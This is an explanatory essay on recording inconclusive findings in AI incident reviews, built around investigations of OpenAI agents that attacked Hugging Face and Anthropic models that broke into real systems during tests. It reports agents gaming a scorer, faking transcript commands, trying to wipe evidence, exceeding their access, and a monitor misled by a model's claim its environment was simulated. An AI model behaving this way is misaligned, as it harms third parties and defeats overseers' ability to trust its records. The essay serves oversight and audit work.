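# Recording inconclusive findings in AI incident reviews and safety audits

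## What an inconclusive finding is and how it differs from a clearance

Investigators record an inconclusive finding when they have examined a concern and can neither confirm it nor rule it out. Reviews of AI incidents and audits of AI companies often end with such findings. Readers easily mistake them for good news, because "we found no evidence of harm" can be true whether the search was thorough or poor.

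In a hypothetical case, an AI agent (a language model with tools for opening files and using a network) works for six hours on a company server that holds customer data. Reviewers later ask whether the agent copied customer data to a machine outside the company. The logs for four of the six hours contain no such transfer, and the logs for the other two are missing. The reviewers' finding should depend on what other evidence they have.

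| Record | What the reviewers have |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A log entry that shows a customer file leaving for an outside address |
| Cleared | A second set of records, say from the network provider, that covers the missing hours, would probably have shown a transfer, and shows none |
| Insufficient evidence | Four clean hours, two missing ones, and nothing to fill the gap |
| Attested | A statement from the company that it had cut the agent's network access during those two hours, which the reviewers did not check |
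| Not examined | Nothing, because the company limited the review to damage on the server and left copying out |

"No harm found" can describe both a clearance and insufficient evidence. A careless writer could also use it for the last two rows, since nobody found harm in those cases either.

An incident review begins after something has gone wrong or may have gone wrong. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, describe its task as reconstructing what the system did, why, and who or what is responsible. An audit begins from an organisation's claims and the standards it has to meet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI developers, defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party of what an organisation does, records, builds and claims.

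Incident reviews and safety audits may both draw on evaluations, which are tests in which someone gives an AI system an input and scores the output. A run is one attempt at one task, from first instruction to last action. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls this a "trial". The transcript is the stored record of a run, including the model's actions and sometimes its written reasoning. A transcript does not prove what happened in the world. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, when the real test is whether a reservation exists in the database. By the same logic, a transcript in which the agent denies having copied anything would not clear the agent.

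### Records that other bodies keep apart

Attested statements are probably the easiest to lose when a finding is written up. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an engagement of a few weeks to a few months, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. The proposal's sample conclusion for this level is that, in three weeks of testing from outside, the auditors found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This wording gives the length of the search and the kind of access, but omits the limits that the proposal itself attaches to the level, where auditors cannot detect abilities that only skilled prompting brings out, undisclosed systems, or deliberate concealment. Without those limits, a reader may well mistake the conclusion for a clearance.

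Older institutions have had to solve the same labelling problem, and financial auditors can formally decline to give an opinion. New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB), which investigates complaints against police officers, distinguishes most of the records in the table. CCRB's *Investigation Results* defines "Substantiated" as sufficient credible evidence that the officer committed the act without legal justification, and "Unfounded" as sufficient credible evidence that the officer did not commit it. Both require a preponderance of the evidence, so the board cannot clear an officer just because the allegation was not proven. If the evidence is insufficient to decide either way, the board records "Unable to Determine". If it cannot get a statement or other necessary cooperation from the alleged victim, it closes the case as "Unable to Investigate" and makes no factual finding.

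The City of Spokane's rules on complaints against police staff use a weaker label, "Not Sustained", for cases with too little evidence either to sustain the complaint or to exonerate the employee fully. The definition is sound, but the label conveys only that the complaint was not sustained, so someone who sees it without the definition may mistake it for an acquittal.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which grades the evidence that chemicals and other exposures cause cancer, classes evidence from human studies as "inadequate" when the studies permit no conclusion about either the presence or the absence of a causal link (*Preamble*, 2019). This category is flawed as a model for AI reviews and audits because it also includes agents on which no human data exist, and so does not separate insufficient evidence from a question that nobody has studied. An older IARC wording,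 reproduced by GreenFacts, required adequate studies in at least two species for a finding closer to a clearance in animal research. That conclusion applied only to the species, tumour sites and exposure levels studied.

### Proof, and the decision that comes after it

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a claim counts as established. Civil courts in England use the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is far stricter and has no agreed numerical threshold. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question.

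Courts need a burden of proof because they have to end the dispute. *In re B (Children)* (2008) was a child-protection case in which the trial judge could not decide whether the alleged abuse took place. Lord Hoffmann explained that in law a disputed fact can only have the value 0 or 1, and that "there is no room for a finding that it might have happened." If the party with the burden of proof does not prove the fact, the court treats it as not having happened.

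Reviewers of an AI incident don't have to decide whether something happened. They can write that it might have happened. If they give up that option, they implicitly place the burden of proof on one side. For example, recording "no copying" because the logs are missing puts the burden on whoever suspected copying. If a company must show that its agent is safe before the agent can access customer data again, the burden is on the company, and it can't meet that burden with the same incomplete logs.

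The gravity of the possible harm bears on what to do next, not on the finding. Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008) quotes a passage from the same case in which Baroness Hale held that neither the seriousness of the allegation nor that of the consequences should make any difference to the standard of proof. In *Re S-B (Children)*, a later case, the UK Supreme Court observed that a smaller likelihood justifies immediate preventive action when the danger is a child's death than when it is a child missing school.

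The finding and the decision are therefore separate entries. The company in the example can record insufficient evidence and still warn its customers, since a needless warning does much less harm than a theft that nobody knows about. It can also record the same finding, do nothing, and be accountable for that choice. If it adjusts the finding to suit the decision, later readers cannot tell what the evidence showed or why the company acted as it did. IARC enforces this separation by having its working groups grade the evidence without recommending regulation, which they leave to governments.

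English family law does not fully separate an inconclusive finding from a clearance. After *In re B*, a court assessing future risk disregards any allegation that it could not find true, because only a proven past event can establish a likelihood of future harm. One can defend that rule as protecting families from losing children on suspicion. It suits AI agents poorly, because they have no comparable claim to protection and their operators would have to ignore what may still be a considerable probability that the allegation is true.

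### What a clean search is worth

How considerable depends on the detection probability, the chance that a search finds a problem that is there. Bayes' rule gives the relation. Write *h* for the probability of harm before the search and *d* for the detection probability, and assume that the search never raises a false alarm. Then the probability of harm after a clean search is

*h*(1 − *d*) / [*h*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *h*)].

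Suppose that *h* is 20%, and imagine 1,000 cases like the one with the missing logs. The agent copied data in 200 of them. A search that detects 90% of those misses 20, so it finds nothing in 820 cases, including 20 (2.4%) where the agent copied data. A search that detects only 30% misses 140, so it finds nothing in 940 cases, including 140 (14.9%) where the agent copied data. In all the cases where either search finds nothing, reviewers would truthfully report the same result.

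How much the four clean hours of logs lower the estimate depends on why the other two hours are missing. If any copying was equally likely in each of the six hours, and the surviving logs would certainly show it, the detection probability is four in six and the estimate falls from 20% to 7.7%. But the agent may have deleted the logs to hide what it did. If any copying had a 90% chance of falling in the missing hours, the detection probability is 10% and the estimate falls only to 18.4%.

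The 20% is usually a guess, but reviewers can report how much a clean search lowers the odds of harm without relying on it. The odds after a clean search equal the odds before it multiplied by (1 − *d*). Reviewers can publish that factor, 0.1 for the better search and 0.7 for the worse, and let readers apply it to their own starting odds. They can sometimes estimate the factor by planting known cases among the records and counting how many the search catches. False alarms affect clean results less than positive ones. If the better search also flags 10% of innocent cases, the probability of harm after a clean result rises from 2.4% to 2.7%, while the probability after a positive result falls from 100% to 69%.

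Showing that harm is unlikely on the balance of probabilities is not enough for a clearance. If the starting probability of copying is 20%, a reviewer who has opened no logs can already say that copying probably did not happen. A clearance also requires a search that would probably have found the harm if it had happened.

Medical statisticians have made this argument for decades. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between treatments. The word implies that the trial has shown there is no difference, when usually it has only failed to show one. Their example was a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had put the necessary sample at 1,800. With so few patients, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant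 result if there was a clinically important difference. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart. In the invented case, a search with a 5% chance of finding what it was looking for would lower the 20% only to 19.2%.

The mistake can also delay a benefit. Only five of 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack had reached statistical significance, yet the pooled data showed a 22% reduction in mortality. Altman and Bland blame the individual non-significant results for a long delay before doctors appreciated the treatment. They advise anyone who hears that "there is no evidence that A causes B" to ask first whether any information exists at all, which separates "not examined" from "insufficient evidence". The next question is how large the effect could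 be, which shows how much harm is still consistent with the data.

### No events in *n* runs

For repeated tests, a simple rule makes that second step quick. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presents the rule for surgeons reporting operations with no complications. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no event in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

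If an agent never copies data in 300 runs, the upper bound on the rate of copying is 1%. Even a 1% rate would mean 100 copies over 10,000 runs.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, limits the rule to independent events with two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Tests of AI models may not meet the first and last of these conditions. Three hundred runs of one task are not a sample of the many tasks that users will set, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in real use. The rule also requires that the tester would see every event. If the grading catches only 30% of the copies, the bound for 300 clean runs rises from 1% to 3.3%. Coverage matters too. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglaries, where no reports from 99% of a city's people are much better evidence that burglary is rare than no reports from 10%, and even then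 only if people report truthfully.

### What is different about AI systems

Reviewers can run an AI model again from the same starting instructions, with no memory of earlier runs, as often as their budget allows. This gives them a source of evidence that other fields lack. Outputs vary between runs, which is why Anthropic recommends several attempts at each task. An agent that copies data in 5% of runs has about a 36% chance of not doing so in any of 20 re-tests. Even a faithful re-test shows only what the model tends to do, not what it did during the two missing hours. Many companies also use a model that runs on its developer's machines, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that the provider may update or retire it without notice between the incident and the investigation. They propose a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model version, configuration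 and surrounding data that produced it. Without such a link, outside reviewers usually cannot verify that they are re-testing the same system.

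## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and some started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 ended up sharing a message board that one of them had improvised inside OpenAI's research systems. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim was apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and announced the link the next day.

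OpenAI then let three outside researchers into its San Francisco offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) addresses seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed, a question OpenAI had asked them to include. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They call their answers preliminary and spend a good part of the 91-page report explaining why.

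### Three visits

The original plan allowed the investigators two days on site, but they ended up with six over three visits, and what they could claim changed with each visit.

On the first visit, at the end of July, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts that it had selected and about 150,000 reconstructed entries from the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million board entries. The full set arrived late on the last day. Most entries were fragments of files, and together they made up more than 70,000 messages and files. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had assembled the data or how much was missing. They proposed a wider request, but offered to go ahead with what they had if they could describe its limits clearly.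 OpenAI chose the second option because the wider request would have taken much longer.

On their second visit, in early August, the investigators tested how much of the agents' activity their transcripts covered. They drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent in their 285 or so transcripts. OpenAI searched harder and matched six. It then repeated the test with about 300 attack messages and traced a quarter of them. The transcripts evidently held a minority of the relevant activity, roughly 30% by OpenAI's estimate. They were also not a random sample, because OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion.

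After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. For the third, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for the board's location, which brought the total to about 1,300 after accounting for overlaps. The investigators could now connect most messages with the agents that wrote and read them, and reconstruct large joint projects in which coordinators assigned work to hundreds of agents. In a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, Cotra said the team understood how the agents had organised themselves only on its last day at OpenAI.

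During that visit, they also found that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If the work had stopped after the second visit, readers would have known that important events might be missing, but nobody would have known that some of the records were false.

### Five kinds of statement

Wijk and colleagues use no fixed scale of labels, but their wording falls into five kinds.

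| Kind of record | Examples |
|---|---|
| Estimated from evidence | Agents in the transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the main board. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. |
| Attested by OpenAI | The transcripts were unredacted. The investigators were missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. |
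| Unlikely but not ruled out | Agents edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board. |
| Not detected, though detection was weak | Subtle falsification of transcripts. Deception by the AI model that helped with the analysis. |
| Out of scope | The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. How training produced the behaviour. Whether OpenAI's remedies work. |

The attested statements are easy to spot because the investigators write "OpenAI stated" or "OpenAI attested" in the sentence itself. They also say they noticed no evidence of redaction, which is slightly reassuring, though a careful redaction would leave little to notice.

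The second attested example in the table concerns the days before the attack, which were in scope because the agreed period began on 26 June. OpenAI attested that a switch to a fresh server on 6 July had erased the earlier message board, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. OpenAI's own technical report describes agents holding administrator access to the same software from 26 June to 4 July and passing credentials to one another. Only OpenAI was in a position to judge whether any of this was a critical step towards the attack on Hugging Face, so the answer still rests largely on the company's word.

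Some statements fall between two rows of the table. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents sent through that software. The investigators say this is consistent with their understanding, though they did not look into it carefully. A hurried reader could easily confuse this figure with the other 95% in the table, which the investigators tested themselves.

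### Falsified transcripts

Agents on the board worked out how to fake the commands and outputs in their transcripts, so that a transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. They wrote in their reasoning that they did this because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, though OpenAI used no such scorer. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

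The investigators found clear evidence of faked exchanges in at least 96 transcripts, a little over 7%. They got this number by having GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript and flag the behaviour. They know that this sweep missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board, so 96 is a minimum and they expect the true share to be somewhat higher. They do not estimate what fraction of the affected transcripts the sweep caught. If it caught 80%, the true number is 120, or 9% of all transcripts. If it caught half, the true number is 192, or 15%.

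All the fakes the investigators found were small tests and obvious once seen. They also looked for subtler fakes and for agents that had faked many exchanges to some further end, and found neither. They don't treat this as a clearance, because a good fake would be designed to be hard to detect. But they give a reason to doubt that good fakes exist. Agents would have had to improve a great deal to get from these crude tests to a well-hidden forgery, and would probably have left some fakes of middling quality along the way. This is a sensible argument, but it depends on a sweep that would catch the middling fakes, and this sweep had missed some of the crude ones.

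Many agents wanted to erase the evidence that they had already seen the answer to their task. Some deleted log files they could reach, which had no effect because OpenAI's transcripts came from another source. Others tried to force their workspace to restart, which would have wiped recent transcript entries, including the record of the attempt. The investigators are still fairly confident that no agent had managed this by 13 July, because the agents discussed their efforts on the board, where messages survive a restart, and those discussions show a long series of failures. The board messages are much better evidence than a search of the transcripts that found nothing, because a successful restart would have left them intact.

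The board itself has no such backup. The investigators searched the transcripts and found agents trying to edit or delete messages, none successfully. They add that the agents had little need to, and judge it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the board. But by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator permissions on the machines that ran it. The investigators had no transcripts from that break-in and did not check whether the board was altered then. Their verdict of "unlikely" is therefore based on a search for the period up to 13 July, but only on an argument about what the agents stood to gain for 19 July. It would have been clearer to record 19 July as not examined.

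### Checking completeness with 100 messages

On the third visit the investigators repeated their tracing exercise with the larger set of transcripts. They again drew 100 messages at random, leaving out file fragments, and had an AI agent search for the action that had posted each one. It found the exact action for 93. For six more it found the agent but not the action, usually because the transcript broke off early or a restart had erased that stretch. One message had no identifiable author. (The breakdown in the appendix adds up to 101, so one of these counts must be slightly off.)

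The investigators concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity, and that the data captured a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because the transcripts of those agents can be incomplete.

One miss in 100 gives a best estimate of 99%. The 95% upper limit on the missing share is about 4.7%, by the same reasoning as the rule for zero events in *n* runs. So "well over 95%" is a fair description of the best estimate, but the sample alone supports only a little over 95%. That is still a large improvement on the three in fifteen from the second visit, and a reader can see where it comes from.

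However, the investigators drew their sample from the board, so it could not include messages that agents had deleted or anything they had sent by another route. Agents also used at least one more board, passed files through outside services, and hid notes in Hugging Face datasets. The investigators' scans of the transcripts suggest that these other routes carried a small minority of the traffic, but this estimate does not come from the sample.

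### A suspect model as the analyst

The investigators had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). They couldn't read everything, so they read selected passages and left most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers. These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. Wijk and colleagues give three reasons to be wary of the agents' analysis.

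The first is plain error. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators took some time to notice the missing data, and they expect that other mistakes remain.

Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent that described this did not make clear that the act was deceptive. A second analysis agent, reviewing the case, suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the submission. In the New York Times article in The Indian Express, Wijk called this tendency the main fault and described the model as "very credulous".

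The last reason is that Sol may have lied. The investigators noticed no lies, but they write that they are not confident they would have detected them. Sol had, after all, cooperated with other agents in activity it recognised as out of bounds, and reading about such cooperation might encourage more of it. This is close to an ideal record of an inconclusive finding, because it includes both the result and the weakness of the search.

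The same problem affects the other negative results. The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts. In one, they looked for agents that had tried to alert a human, and found three to six that considered it but none that did. In another, they looked for attempts to deceive humans, and found only rare and weak signs. They caution that they could have missed stronger examples, especially if there were only a few. If Sol interprets misconduct charitably, all these sweeps err in the same direction, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among twelve different readers would be. Asking a second Sol agent to check the first does not solve this, as the episode with the stolen credentials shows.

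The investigators measured the reliability of one of their tools, a method for estimating the times of individual actions, which the transcripts did not give. They hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and compared each with the estimate. The median error was about 12 seconds, although a few estimates in sparse stretches were off by hours. OpenAI also supplied 20 true times as a separate check. The investigators report no comparable test for the behaviour sweeps. They could have planted fake transcripts among the real ones, though it is understandable that they didn't, given how little time they had.

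The investigators do not claim that Sol was a good substitute for a person. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but say they could not have read everything by hand in the time they had. That seems right, and it means the alternative to using Sol was a far smaller investigation.

### The model that nobody could run

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The investigators could not query this model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because after the incident the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access".

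OpenAI encrypted the model, which was a sensible way to contain it when it had just broken into another company. But this also meant the investigators could not re-test it, so they could learn about its motives only from what it had written at the time. They had Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in the records of other agents' runs. Sol judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and the solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to inspect these classifications closely, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. With a working copy of the model, they could have told new agents that the scorer would not read their transcripts and seen whether the agents lost interest in faking the transcripts. OpenAI did not destroy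 the model, so someone may still be able to settle such questions.

### Who set the limits

OpenAI set the dates under investigation, had the right to redact any non-public information, and let the investigators study the transcripts only at its offices. Several critics think these limits undermined the investigation. The New York Times article in The Indian Express quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, as saying that the investigation "only covered a small part of the things that went on here". He thinks the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure is probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argued that AI companies could give outsiders access, since outsiders already have access to nuclear and aircraft systems,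 whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

Shlegeris's complaint is about a question that the investigators did not examine, so studying the July transcripts more carefully would not have answered it. Wijk and colleagues openly list the topics they excluded and repeat in footnotes that particular points were out of scope. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims. The public has only OpenAI's account of the part of the incident that Shlegeris thinks matters most.

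The redactions also limited what readers can check. OpenAI allowed the investigators to quote 30 of the more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in their private report, and they had to paraphrase others. The investigators calculated that the restarts had erased 7.5% of the activity, but they thought this was too high and settled on an estimate of 3–4%. OpenAI redacted their reasons for lowering it, so readers have to take the lower figure on trust. The investigators did secure a useful safeguard. A statement on the first page says that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. If the two sides could not agree on how to describe an important redaction, the agreement let the investigators use that statement to signal it.

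The investigators write in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they were aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in after the next serious incident. They say this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

The admission is unusually candid, and the worry behind it is reasonable while outside reviews and incident reporting remain voluntary. But a reader can't tell which passages the investigators softened because of that worry. The counts of transcripts and messages are probably the least affected, since the investigators say OpenAI's edits addressed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone as well as errors. The wording around those counts deserves more suspicion. If every reviewer who hopes to be invited back softens its findings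 in the same way, published reviews as a group will favour the companies.

### The caveats in OpenAI's report and in the press

OpenAI's own report omits some of the hedges. Wijk and colleagues write that two models accounted for the vast majority or all of the agents in the attack, and that they cannot rule out a small contribution from others. OpenAI states that two models were involved. The company may well know this, since it has the full records, but it was also the party under review. It also states without qualification that the activity had no impact on its customers' data, and readers cannot tell from that sentence whether OpenAI ruled out an impact or only found no evidence of one.

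Elsewhere OpenAI is more careful. Agents had planted an altered piece of software in a trusted location inside its research systems, and OpenAI reports that it "found no evidence" that any other process ran it. This wording is better than a flat denial, but OpenAI does not explain in that passage what trace such a run would have left or whether it still had the relevant records. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Readers don't know which findings were validated, so they cannot move particular statements out of the attested category.

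Press reports varied in how they handled the investigation's caveats. Mother Jones quoted the most awkward one in full, that the investigators doubted they would have caught Sol lying. The New York Times article in The Indian Express explained the limits on scope and time at length, but also reported that the agents had successfully figured out how to cover up evidence of their actions. That fairly describes the faked commands, but the article omitted that the investigators had seen only small trials and no successful erasure of earlier entries. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". It also described the attack as an attempt to obtain answers, which the investigators had tentatively ranked as the lesser of the two motives.

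Other outlets led with OpenAI's conduct. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) opened with the signals the company had missed, and Forlini (2026) promised in the headline of *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* to cover what OpenAI still had not disclosed. Both angles are legitimate, and neither depends on the doubts about transcripts and AI analysts, which are harder to fit into a headline.

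### Reviews since September

In October METR and Redwood Research published a summary of a separate pilot review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. One researcher from each organisation had worked inside the company between 21 July and 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, and the summary records this as a claim they had not verified. The terms of disclosure were worse than in August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

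METR has begun to investigate incidents at Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In November OpenAI named METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, as outside assessors of its internal models and safeguards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) sets out the terms. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and will choose which staff Apollo may interview. Transluce will have access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. As described so far, none of these projects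 includes an outside account of what the agents did inside OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

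## Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs

In July 2026, Anthropic wanted to find out whether its large archive of security tests contained an incident. It knew of none, whereas the researchers at OpenAI already knew that an attack had taken place and wanted to learn how.

### Three incidents in six runs

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its test runs for signs that a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. Some transcripts suggested this on the first day, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found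 six in which a model had broken into the systems of a real organisation.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. A contractor, Irregular, supplied the test environment. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the last, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

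### The other 141,000 runs

Anthropic reported no finding on the remaining 141,000 runs, and many readers will have assumed that they were harmless. Anyone recording these runs can write no more than "no harm found", because Anthropic published neither its screening method nor an estimate of how often the screen missed a case. People cannot have read all the transcripts in two days, and in September Anthropic confirmed that it had relied on an "agentic search", in which AI agents did much of the work.

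The count also depends on Anthropic's definition of an incident, which required a model to reach the internet and then gain unauthorised access to someone's systems. Anthropic did not say in how many of the 141,006 runs, if any, a model reached the internet but attacked without success or only looked around.

The total number of cases implied by the six found runs depends heavily on the detection probability. If the screen catches each case half the time, the best estimate is about twelve cases, with six still undetected in the archive. There could even be 20, since the screen would then find six or fewer about 6% of the time. The uncertainty is greater than this calculation suggests, because four of the six runs attacked the same company and a search that found one would probably have found the others.

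Anthropic could have measured the detection probability by planting transcripts of known break-ins among the ordinary ones. If the screen had caught all 29 of 29 planted transcripts, Anthropic could have claimed a detection probability of at least 90% with 95% confidence, because a worse screen would catch all 29 less than 5% of the time. At 90% detection, a screen that found six runs would have missed less than one on average.

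Reading a random sample of the runs that the screen passed over is much less informative when cases are rare. If reviewers read 300 such runs and found nothing, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the share missed at about 1%, or some 1,400 runs. If the screen had missed ten runs, reviewers would have to read about 36,500 transcripts, over a quarter of the archive, for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

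Planted cases are also limited, because they only measure detection of similar cases. Anthropic later tried one of its routine monitors, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 to read stored transcripts, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. This is good evidence that an AI reader can miss a serious case when the model's own account makes it sound harmless, although this monitor was not the July screen, whose design is still mostly unknown. A fair set of planted cases would need to include many with such accounts.

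### The fourth incident

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, added a fourth incident. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable during an exercise from the same contractor. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented this, and seven later attempts also failed. The model then broke into a third party's machine, collected passwords and read one person's personal information.

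Anthropic does not say whether this run was among the 141,006, but its wording suggests that it was not. The July search "missed a set of transcripts that also turned out to have internet access", and Anthropic scanned that set only in August, after finding it while assembling material for METR. If the run was in that set, nobody had opened the January transcript in July, and its status then was "not examined". The July post described the 141,006 as runs where Claude could have obtained internet access, did not warn that there might be others, and dated the earliest incidents to April.

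Neither planted cases nor random sampling would have exposed this gap, since both test how well a screen works on the runs in its list. Anthropic needed to check the list against a separate record of every test it had run, such as the contractor's logs. Wijk and colleagues did something similar at OpenAI when they drew messages from the agents' board and checked whether they had the transcripts those messages came from. Anthropic found its gap only because it was preparing for an outside review, which suggests that such reviews can be useful even before they begin.

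### A wider net

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that this search found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

This search is much better than the one in July, and Anthropic describes its two stages but gives no miss rate for either. Finding all four known incidents is weak evidence that the miss rate is low, because a search that caught only 47% of cases would find all four one time in twenty. The four were also unusually easy tests, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like and all of them came from one contractor's environments. If Claude wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts,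 people would have about 9,200 false alarms to check. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but would probably miss more real cases.

The phrase "of similar or worse severity" does not rule out milder cases, and Anthropic does not say whether it found any. Anthropic also excluded from the assessment an incident that the UK AI Security Institute had reported in its own testing of Mythos 5.

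Anthropic knew about all four incidents before it began the wider search, but The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* credits the scan with finding them. The search's ability to find incidents that nobody has already identified is therefore still untested.

### What Anthropic took back

In July Anthropic reported "no evidence", in the runs it described, that any model had goals beyond its assigned task. It was careful to limit the claim to those runs and not extend it to the other 141,000. But the evidence was mostly what the models had written while they worked, and elsewhere in the post Anthropic stated as fact that Claude "believed" its targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend.

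By September Anthropic thought it should not have relied on the models' own statements to make such strong claims about their beliefs. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident transcript on its own, and those copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled about 1% that way. Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing its package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model carried on about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live stopped it from using its original route.

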